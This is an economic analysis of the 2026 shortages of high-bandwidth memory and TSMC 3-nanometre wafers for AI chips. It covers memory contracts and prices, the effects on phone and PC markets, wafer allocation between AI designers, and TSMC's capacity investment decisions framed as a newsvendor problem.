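According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4 nearly four times. The copper columns and the circuits for the wide connection leave less room on each die for memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad joint can ruin a stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks. Customers have also asked for HBM4 speeds that memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable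 yields.

The amount of ordinary DRAM that each chip displaces is this ratio multiplied by the chip's memory, which is growing. The table shows how much ordinary DRAM could have been made from the wafer area used for the HBM on three Nvidia GPUs, and how many phones with 12 gigabytes each that DRAM could have supplied.

| GPU | HBM | Area per bit compared with ordinary DRAM | Equivalent ordinary DRAM | Equivalent phones |
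|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 3 times | 423 GB | 35 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3 times | 864 GB | 72 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 4 times | 1,152 GB | 96 |

A Rubin GPU has about twice the memory of an H200 but takes 2.7 times as much DRAM wafer area. If Nvidia sold 50% more Rubin GPUs than H200s, it would use four times as much DRAM wafer area. The memory in a million Rubin GPUs takes as much wafer area as the memory in 96 million phones, roughly a tenth of a year's worldwide phone sales.

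If HBM makes up a share *h* of all DRAM bits and takes *r* times the normal area per bit, its share of the wafer area is

$$\frac{hr}{hr + (1 - h)}$$

Chiam and colleagues' demand figures for 2026 imply that HBM is about 9% of all DRAM bits, or 23% of the wafer area if *r* = 3. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) cites a similar projection, that AI would take about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026.

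### Who took the HBM in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that about 38% of the world's HBM went somewhere other than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2024. Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. The four designers' share jumped in early 2025, partly because the controls had removed their Chinese competitors. By the second half of the year they were taking nearly all the supply, as they moved to chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300 and Google's Ironwood.

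The quarterly shares are uncertain. Even for all of 2025, the four companies' estimated use exceeds the estimated world supply in about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations, which is impossible.

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs grew from around half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025.

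HBM's share of an AI chip's cost has probably risen further. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between 3 and 5.50 dollars per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU would cost between 6,900 and 12,700 dollars, about as much as manufacturing an entire B200, or more. The price of HBM now substantially affects what customers pay for an AI chip, unlike the price of TSMC's wafers. Companies that design their own chips pay the memory makers' margins too, and SK Hynix's operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter of 2026.

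### Contracts, deposits and thinner stacks

Memory makers ration their output mainly through long contracts. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 large customers, usually for five years, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Customers pay deposits, and prices follow the market within an agreed range. SK Hynix told investors on 28 October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

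Samsung reported a day later that it had sold all its HBM for 2027. It has long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers and is negotiating with another 10. The buyers include phone, car and network equipment companies as well as data-centre operators, which suggests that companies outside AI now also feel they must reserve memory years ahead. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines in them.

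SK Hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Real demand may be lower, because buyers in a shortage often place the same order with several suppliers.

Some customers have responded by putting less memory on each chip. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that they are replacing 12-layer stacks with 8-layer ones, and that the market believes Nvidia is among them. The memory dies for 100,000 chips with 12-layer stacks are enough for 150,000 chips with 8-layer stacks. With the same dies, each chip has a third less memory, so it can serve fewer users or shorter contexts. Dies that hold more would reduce the loss. An 8-layer stack of 4-gigabyte dies would hold 32 gigabytes, close to the 36 gigabytes of the older 12-layer stack of 3-gigabyte dies.

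### Why new factories are slow to help

Patel explains that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Demand for long contexts was growing by 2024, but it took about a year to show up in memory prices, and the companies waited another three to six months before they started to build. A new factory takes about two years, so Patel expected little relief before late 2027 or 2028. The immediate limit is clean-room space, since a company can't install an EUV machine without a finished building.

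Some capacity will arrive sooner. SK Hynix expects its M15X factory in Cheongju to reach full output at the end of 2026, and Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. SK Hynix also plans to invest considerably more in 2027 than in 2026.

New factories may add fewer bits than their size suggests, because newer generations of HBM use more wafer area. Samsung says the dies for HBM4E and HBM5 will be larger and need more wiring steps. It expects the shortage to last through 2028, while SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030. Both companies benefit when investors believe in a long shortage, but the market research firm IDC, which sells no memory, also expects no relief until late 2028, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026).

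### Prices at the end of 2026

The table shows how much DRAM contract prices rose from each quarter to the next. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), and the later ones are TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM.

| Quarter | Rise over previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% |
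| Q1 2027 | 5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each |

Together, the increases for 2026 make DRAM almost three times as expensive in the last quarter as in the first. Under the 2027 forecasts, the price would rise another 8% to 31%.

Long contracts with price caps cover nearly half of all memory purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Average prices therefore no longer fully reflect the shortage, and their slower growth doesn't mean that memory is becoming easier to buy. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long contracts, since TrendForce expects the makers' total output to keep growing.

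High prices for ordinary DRAM can also hold back HBM production. Patel put the price of ordinary DRAM at about 12 dollars per gigabyte in March, or 1.50 dollars per gigabit. HBM4 takes four times the wafer area per gigabit, so it would have to sell for about 6 dollars per gigabit to earn the same revenue per wafer. That is above the top of TrendForce's price range for 2027, and ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive since March. Chiam and colleagues warned that HBM buyers would have to pay more to persuade memory makers to give them additional wafers. Part of the competing demand comes from AI companies themselves, because their servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM.

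TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce also expects total spending to grow by 50% that year, so spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would have to fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the growth in chip orders.

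### Phones and computers

Memory costs for phone makers have risen about 350% since last year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, the largest drop on record. PC shipments fell 20%, although IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes part of that drop to sellers who had stocked up before prices rose.

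| Forecast change in shipments | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones (IDC) | −14% | −12.6%, to 953 million |
| Phones (Counterpoint) | −13.9% | −6% |
| PCs (IDC) | −13.9%, to 255 million | −11.2% |

Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) gives IDC's phone forecasts, and IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) gives Counterpoint's. The PC forecasts come from 199IT's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026) and Hunt. IDC's figures imply about 1.09 billion phones in 2026, so Patel's March forecast of 800 million was much too pessimistic.

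The shortage affects cheap phones most. Patel roughly estimates that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple around 50 dollars and cost about 150 by March. Apple can absorb or pass on an extra 100 dollars on a 1,000-dollar phone, but the maker of a 150-dollar phone cannot do the same with its own increase, even though the phone contains far less memory. Manufacturers have raised prices, reduced memory and withdrawn low-margin models. Some companies now offer PC memory modules with half the usual number of dies. Ke, an engineer at the computer-parts maker Gigabyte, estimates that these modules reduce performance by less than 10% for office work, but by 40% to 60% for tasks that depend on memory bandwidth.

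Lower sales of phones and PCs free a limited amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free memory bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But by their own ratio, the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM. A fall of 14%, as IDC forecasts for 2026, would therefore provide 11% to 15% more HBM, and only if none of the freed capacity went to ordinary servers. The real gain is smaller because the lost phone sales are mostly of cheap models with little memory.

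### The fear of another glut

Memory makers have reason to be careful about expanding. Ordinary DRAM from different companies is largely interchangeable, and a finished factory costs almost as much to leave idle as to run. In a glut, each company therefore keeps producing even as prices collapse. The German memory maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012. In the 2023 slump, Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won.

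Long contracts are supposed to prevent another cycle of boom and bust. Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that the market is becoming steadier, for now. Deposits make it costly for customers to cancel, but prices can still fall within the contracts' agreed range, and almost half of SK Hynix's capacity isn't covered.

Buyers are also stockpiling, as they often do before a glut. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that PC makers keep buying DRAM despite weak sales because they expect less to be available in 2027. Some phone makers have raised production for a similar reason. If AI spending slowed as the new factories opened, these stockpiles would make prices fall further.

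SK Hynix is hedging against this. It is speeding up construction of its new factory buildings but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This shortens the wait for new memory from about two years to the time it takes to get and install the machines. But SK Hynix could also choose to leave space for more HBM production unused.

### Was memory a tighter limit than TSMC?

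DRAM prices nearly tripled in 2026, while TSMC was only considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20%. This difference is weak evidence that memory was scarcer than packaging, because TSMC keeps its prices stable in a shortage and rations capacity instead.

The move to 8-layer stacks is better evidence. Using less memory per chip lets a designer make more chips only if it can also get the logic dies and packaging for them. If that is why Nvidia is switching, TSMC can make more chips for it than it could equip with taller stacks. However, this explanation comes from SK Hynix, which would rather present the change as a sign of strong demand than as a fall in orders. Nvidia has also reportedly lowered its speed requirements for HBM4, so it may be choosing 8-layer stacks partly because they are easier to make.

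In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues ranked the limits differently, putting TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers first and memory second. They expected designers who got more wafers to run short of HBM soon afterwards. The two limits were probably close for most of the year, with memory the tighter one only for designers who had reserved plenty of wafers.

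## The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

In 2025, AI companies had little trouble getting logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers that year, or around 400,000 out of 3.2 to 3.5 million. It calculated the total by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price and adding about a tenth for other foundries. Because their share was so small, the four designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

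AI chips and phone chips also mostly came from different production lines. Phone makers tend to move to a new node first because their chips are small. For example, at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, which might be typical of a young process, a 1-square-centimetre phone processor would have a yield of 74%, compared with 9% for an 8-square-centimetre AI die. Apple put N3 chips in its phones and laptops from 2023, while Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs used 4-nanometre versions of the older N5 process.

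### Why the designers moved to N3 together

By 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, had matured. According to Chiam and colleagues, its first version had poor yields and cost too much for the extra density it offered. TSMC then introduced N3E, a cheaper version that needs far fewer EUV steps, followed by a further refinement, N3P. By 2026, all the main AI chip families used N3 or were moving to it.

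| Designer | Main chip in 2025 | Node | New chips in 2026 | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | 4 nm (N5 family) | Rubin | N3P |
| Google | TPU v6 | N5 | TPU v7 and v8 | N3 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 | Trainium3 | N3P |
| AMD | MI350 | N3 | MI400 | N2 for the compute dies, N3 for the others |

Google already had TPU v7 in production in 2025, but it greatly increased its orders in 2026. Meta is also moving its MTIA chips to N3, though in much smaller numbers.

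Other chips in AI data centres need N3 wafers too. Nvidia's Vera server processor uses N3P, and the switches that link Rubin GPUs within a rack use N3. Newer chips for the network between racks also use N3, including the signal processors in its optical cables. AI agents add to the demand for server processors because an agent that runs programs or searches files does much of that work on an ordinary processor.

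TSMC therefore can't give all its AI wafers to GPUs and TPUs. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that the company works with customers to balance wafers between ordinary processors, GPUs and custom AI chips (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

TSMC wasn't ready for so many customers at once. It had been slow to raise its investment after the AI boom began, and it doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has already reached its planned size.

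### AI's share of N3 wafers

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. They combined SemiAnalysis' model of TSMC's factories with its forecasts of how many AI chips each designer would ship. Their estimates include host processors and networking chips, while Epoch AI's 12% covers only four designers' AI chips but also includes N5 wafers. Comparing their estimates with Epoch AI's therefore doesn't show how fast AI's share grew.

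TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). That is about 2 million a year. A 60% share would be about 1.2 million wafers, roughly three times as many as the four designers took from all advanced nodes in 2025. Some of these wafers are used for processors and switches, but AI companies still buy N5 wafers as well for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

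SemiAnalysis estimates phone makers' orders for 2026 at 437,000 N3 wafers, a little over a fifth of the total. Most of the rest goes to processors for laptops and other computers.

TSMC's accounts confirm that N3 production grew quickly. N3 made up 23% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, and 33% a year later. Total quarterly revenue rose over the same year from $33.1 billion (TSMC, 2025) to $46.7 billion. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate as total revenue, N3 revenue doubled. Some of that growth may come from higher prices, since TechNode reported in June that N3 prices would probably rise by 15% in the second half of the year. Even so, TSMC sold many more N3 wafers than a year before, and the shortage arose because demand grew faster than production.

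### Running a factory above 100%

Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 lines to run at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. A factory's rated capacity is a planning figure based on a certain time for each step and a certain amount of maintenance, and it is usually calculated as if the factory carries out every step on its own machines. Output can exceed this figure if engineers shorten the steps or keep the machines running for longer.

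TSMC can also send some of the work to other factories. The coarser wiring layers, for example, don't need the newest equipment. Suppose an N3 factory is rated at 100,000 wafers a month because its busiest group of machines can't process more. If another factory does a tenth of those machines' work, each wafer needs only 90% as much time on them. The N3 factory can then finish about 111,000 wafers a month, so its utilisation is 111%.

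Wei confirmed in July that TSMC was sharing capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 lines, raising productivity in all its factories and converting N5 machines in Taiwan to make N3 wafers.

Converting N5 machines to N3 adds less to the supply of AI chips than it seems to, because N5 lines also make them, including Blackwell and Cerebras' wafer-sized processors. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28%, according to the July transcript and 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the October earnings call. TSMC's total revenue rose by 16% over the same period, so N5 revenue was probably about flat while N3 revenue grew by more than a quarter. TSMC has therefore not sharply reduced N5 production so far, but it has little spare N5 capacity to convert if Blackwell stays in demand.

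### What a quarter of the phone wafers would provide

Chiam and colleagues calculated how many more AI chips could be made if TSMC gave some of the phone makers' wafers to AI chip designers. Moving 5% of those wafers would provide about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25%, or about 109,000 wafers, would provide about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

There are more TPUs, but each is much less powerful. Rubin performs about 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, equivalent to 8.8 H100s. The table compares the two ways of using the wafers. It assumes that each Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, at Patel's figure of 2.5 terabytes per second each, and uses Google's specifications for the TPU v7 of 192 gigabytes of memory and 7.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

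| | Rubin | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| Chips per N3 wafer | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 6.2 million | 3.5 million |
| Total HBM bandwidth | 14 million TB/s | 11 million TB/s |
| Total HBM capacity | 202 million GB | 288 million GB |

By this measure, the same wafers provide almost 80% more computing power if Nvidia gets them. The difference, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, is larger than all the TPU capacity Broadcom shipped in its record third quarter. The ranking would reverse only if a Rubin were worth fewer than five H100s. TSMC's choice of customer therefore affects how much AI compute the world gets as well as who owns it.

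Rubin's lead shrinks to about a quarter for generating tokens, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs get closer to their rated speed than GPUs do, which would also narrow the gap in arithmetic speed.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Google, because the TPU v7 is a year older than Rubin. If the newer TPU 8t is half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones, and TSMC gets as many from a wafer as it does TPU v7s, 1.5 million of them would equal 4.8 million H100s. Rubin would still be ahead, but by about 30% instead of 80%.

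The estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer is surprisingly low. A Rubin has two processor dies of nearly the maximum size. With 64 such dies on a wafer and a yield of 70%, TSMC should get enough dies for about 22 GPUs per wafer, or 2.4 million GPUs from 109,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis probably allowed for the host processors and switches that each GPU needs, and perhaps for low early yields. If its estimate for Rubin is instead too low, Nvidia's advantage per wafer is even greater.

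More wafers would help only if designers could also get memory and packaging for the extra chips. The 700,000 Rubins would add about 5% to total HBM demand in 2026, by SemiAnalysis' figures, and the 1.5 million TPUs would add about 7%. But Rubin's HBM4 takes more wafer area per bit than the TPU's HBM3E, so memory makers would have to give up a similar amount of ordinary DRAM production for either chip. The memory makers have sold out, so even another 5% would be hard to find.

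TSMC has no obvious reason to choose the option with the most computing power. It charges by the wafer, so it earns roughly the same from 109,000 wafers whether they become GPUs or TPUs. It may prefer to keep several large customers so that it doesn't depend on one.

### Who got more wafers later in the year

In June, Wei said that supply was "a little bit tight" and that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By July, Wei was calling the gap between demand and supply "so big".

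TSMC changed its allocations over the summer. Chen reported in September that Amazon's chip division, Annapurna, was getting more N3 capacity because it had sent more AI chip designs to TSMC for production. Chen also linked changes in TSMC's capacity to MediaTek and Google's TPU. Apple and Nvidia, which books capacity early, still had the largest allocations.

Amazon's larger allocation increases the world's total AI compute if the wafers would otherwise have gone to phone makers, but may reduce it if they would have gone to Nvidia's Rubin chips.

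Google's share is harder to track because Broadcom orders most of its TPUs. According to *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026), Broadcom has become one of TSMC's three largest customers within three years, mainly because of the custom chips it designs for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that Google's allocation has grown a lot, but it doesn't show by how much.

The shortage hadn't eased by the end of the year. According to the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经, Wei said on the October earnings call that the gap between supply and demand remained large, and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean account of the same call, reports a forecast that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

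At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, AMD chief executive Lisa Su asked for more wafers from the stage. TSMC's Wei replied that there were none left. He jokingly told customers to ask the equipment makers instead, blaming late deliveries by ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」*. In July, TSMC's finance chief had said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

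TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong, and it made its October forecast while chip shares were falling. Customers may also be asking for more than they need. Wei said in July that each customer's forecast might be honest but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because they can't all win as much business as they expect. TSMC says it lowers its estimates to allow for this and checks the progress of its customers' data centres. The shortage is probably real, but total orders overstate it.

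### How much more phone makers can give up

Chiam and colleagues considered phones the most likely source of extra wafers. In March, phone makers were still ordering enough chips for phone sales to grow by a few per cent in 2026, but SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10%. If phone makers cut their N3 orders by 15%, the freed wafers could be enough for about 400,000 Rubin GPUs or 900,000 TPUs.

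The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because the memory shortage has hurt cheap phones most and their processors generally use older nodes. N3 is for expensive models, such as iPhones and phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, while worldwide phone shipments fell by 22% from a year earlier. Phone makers didn't necessarily get more wafers, since new models were coming out that quarter and N2 wafers cost more than N3 ones, but the rise suggests that they weren't cutting their orders much.

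TSMC also rations its wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. At the Arizona ceremony, Wei called Apple, AMD and Nvidia good friends and asked what the others would do if one of them got everything, according to 何. AI companies can therefore take wafers from phone makers only as fast as TSMC is willing to reallocate them.

Phone makers are also choosing to move their newest processors from N3 to N2. SemiAnalysis believes the N3 shortage has sped up this move. N2 accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. If every phone processor left N3, the 437,000 wafers could make 2.8 million Rubins a year at SemiAnalysis' rate.

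That much relief is unlikely in 2027. Companies usually move only their new models to N2 and keep making the older ones on N3 to avoid redoing the layout. N2 was also in short supply by September. AI companies are starting to use it, beginning with AMD's MI400, so phone makers that move to N2 will soon be competing with them for wafers again.

Other buyers could also give up N3 wafers. Amazon and Google may have Samsung make their next server processors because TSMC is short of capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *台積產能吃緊 三星有望趁勢搶下AWS、Google下一代伺服器CPU訂單* (2026). That would leave more of TSMC's advanced wafers for AI chips, but only once those processors reach production.

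SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2027 already includes much of the N3 capacity that phones and computers can give up. Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in 2026 and 120 in 2027. AI's supply would rise from 60 wafers to 103, an increase of 72%. Of the 43 extra wafers, 20 would come from new capacity and 23 from other customers. That would leave 17 wafers for everyone else, and taking all of them would increase AI's supply by only 16%. From 2028, AI companies would have to rely almost entirely on their share of N2 and on new N3 factories for additional wafers. TSMC plans to open the first of these factories in Tainan in the first half of 2027.

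## TSMC's investment decisions and other foundries

A foundry must decide how many machines to install years before it knows how many wafers its customers will buy, and customers can cut their orders much more quickly. If TSMC builds too little, it loses sales, and if it builds too much, it has to pay for idle factories. In January 2026, C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending more than 50 billion dollars that year and that a careless decision would be "a big disaster", according to LSEG's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

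### How much capacity a foundry should build

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. For a foundry, the excess cost is what it loses when capacity for one wafer stays idle. The shortage cost is the profit it misses when a customer wants a wafer that it can't make. Extra capacity is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by the shortage cost, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by the excess cost. The foundry should therefore build until

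$$P(\text{demand} > \text{capacity}) = \frac{\text{excess cost}}{\text{excess cost} + \text{shortage cost}}$$

Suppose a foundry sells wafers for 18,000 dollars each. (All the numbers here are invented.) Each wafer takes 3,000 dollars of materials and energy, which the foundry saves if it doesn't make the wafer, and its share of the factory and machines is another 6,000 dollars, which the foundry pays either way. The excess cost is then 6,000 dollars and the shortage cost is the lost profit of 9,000 dollars, so the foundry should accept a 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 9,000) = 40% chance of a shortage.

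The foundry's customers ask for 200,000 wafers a month, but it thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000. It builds capacity for 160,000, a fifth less than they asked for, because there is a 40% chance that demand will exceed that number. The table shows how this capacity changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Excess cost | Shortage cost | Accepted chance of a shortage | Wafers per month |
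|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $6,000 | $9,000 | 40% | 160,000 |
| Customers lose a deposit of $4,000 per wafer if they cancel | $2,000 | $9,000 | 18% | 182,000 |
| The foundry charges $30,000 per wafer | $6,000 | $21,000 | 22% | 178,000 |
| Half of the customers it can't serve wait and buy later | $6,000 | $4,500 | 57% | 143,000 |
| An AI chip company that earns $114,000 per wafer owns the factory | $6,000 | $114,000 | 5% | 195,000 |

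AI chip companies want much more capacity than a foundry wants to build because they earn far more from each wafer. The chips from one wafer of H100s sold for about a million dollars, so when TSMC lacks the capacity to make a wafer, Nvidia loses many times as much as TSMC does. But TSMC alone pays for any machines that sit idle.

Deposits shift some of that risk to the customer, provided the customer loses the money if it cancels. TSMC had about 126 billion dollars in cash and securities at the end of September, according to 张, so a refundable advance would hardly affect its investment decision. Even a non-refundable deposit protects the foundry only for the length of the contract, and a factory can run for much longer. Deposits also discourage customers from exaggerating their demand, which makes the foundry's forecast more accurate.

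Weak competition has the opposite effect, because if customers have nowhere else to go, the foundry can serve many of them later and loses less by keeping them waiting. Wei said in April that TSMC plans capacity around its customers' demand, not its competitors, but in July he told analysts that it always considers the competition.

The basic model leaves out TSMC's ability to convert machines from one node to another, which makes overbuilding at N5, for example, less costly than in the model.

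### Did TSMC underestimate AI demand?

TSMC's critics argue that it invested too little, and they have a good case based on its spending after 2022. TSMC invested about 66 billion dollars in 2021 and 2022 together, then spent slightly less per year just as the AI boom began. The figures up to 2025 come from the January call or are calculated from its totals.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
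|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 (average) | $33 billion | about 50% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | about 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC's investment spending has doubled since 2024, but only because its revenue has doubled too. It now invests a much smaller share of its revenue than it did before the boom.

Spending less in 2023 may have been reasonable at the time, because sales of phones and computers were weak. The newsvendor model also implies that a foundry should accept some risk of a shortage. If the whole cost of a wafer were factory cost, the acceptable chance of a shortage would equal one minus the gross margin. TSMC's gross margin was about 56% in 2024 and 66% in the third quarter of 2026, so the acceptable chance fell from 44% to 34%. These figures are rough. TSMC can avoid some costs by making fewer wafers,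 which lowers the acceptable chance, but new machines cost more than its partly written-off older ones, which raises it.

TSMC has been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024, according to an analyst on the January call, and Wei expects supply to remain tight in 2027. That would be a four-year shortage, which is long for a company with such high margins. A low estimate of demand in 2023 limits supply every year until new factories open, so the shortage doesn't mean TSMC misjudged demand four separate times.

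TSMC expected its sales to grow by nearly 30% in 2026, raised that forecast in April and July, and raised it again to 44% in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). These increases mostly reflect higher output, higher prices and a more expensive mix of products. They are weak evidence of whether TSMC misjudged demand, because it was already selling nearly all the advanced wafers it could make.

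In January TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by nearly 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. Revenue grew by 36% in 2025 and will probably grow by 44% in 2026, so growth could then slow to 16% a year and TSMC would still meet that forecast. Wei conceded that month that TSMC "used to be conservative", so its internal plans may have been more ambitious. TSMC probably did underestimate AI demand, but even if it had known exactly how likely each level of demand was, it would have built less than its customers wanted.

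In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget from 52–56 billion dollars to 60–64 billion. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and more expensive machines as the second, so part of the increase doesn't add capacity. Newer nodes also need more investment for each wafer of monthly output.

TSMC kept the budget unchanged in October. It had spent 40.6 billion dollars in the first three quarters, so to meet it, TSMC would have to spend another 19 to 23 billion in the fourth, when its previous quarterly record was 15.7 billion. TSMC also said that the supply of machines was tight, so some of the spending may slip into 2027.

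TSMC hasn't given a budget for 2027, but it says spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. The average analyst forecast for 2027 alone is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

### How TSMC checks its customers' plans

Better information reduces the risk of building new capacity. Before setting the 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy their chips. He asked for evidence that AI was improving the cloud companies' business and looked at their finances. TSMC also examined the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment. By October it was sending its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and reported that the results were good.

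These checks can show whether a customer will be able to install its chips next year, which makes TSMC's wafers less likely to end up in storage. They are much less useful for predicting demand in 2029, when many of the factories TSMC is now planning will be running. The cloud companies also have an interest in encouraging TSMC to expand, and they wouldn't pay for its idle machines. They told Wei that silicon was the bottleneck and that TSMC needn't worry about anything else.

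### When new factories will add wafers

Most of TSMC's 2026 spending can't increase wafer output before 2028. Wei said in January that the spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only "a little bit" in 2027. A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, Wei said in LSEG's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

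TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October. It plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, but some of these are packaging plants. In April it announced three new N3 factories, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it added a second one in Tainan. That factory is due to start production only about a year and a half after the announcement, so TSMC had probably already prepared the site.

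The table shows estimates of how much of a full year's output each factory could contribute, assuming each one starts midway through the period TSMC has announced and increases its output steadily for 18 months.

| N3 factory | Start of volume production | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | First half of 2027 | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | 5% | 58% | 99% |
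| Tainan, second new factory | First half of 2028 | – | 19% | 81% |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | – | 8% | 67% |

TSMC hasn't said how large these factories will be. If each could eventually make 30,000 wafers a month, together they would add about 84,000 wafers in 2027, 600,000 in 2028 and 1.25 million in 2029. TSMC's existing N3 lines could make about 2 million a year in mid-2026, so the new factories would increase supply by only 4% in 2027 but 30% in 2028.

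Finished AI chips arrive later still because TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, by Epoch AI's estimate. Dies made after early September 2027 would therefore go into chips that ship in 2028. Under the same assumptions, the first new Tainan factory would have made about 24,000 wafers by then, and the Arizona factory almost none.

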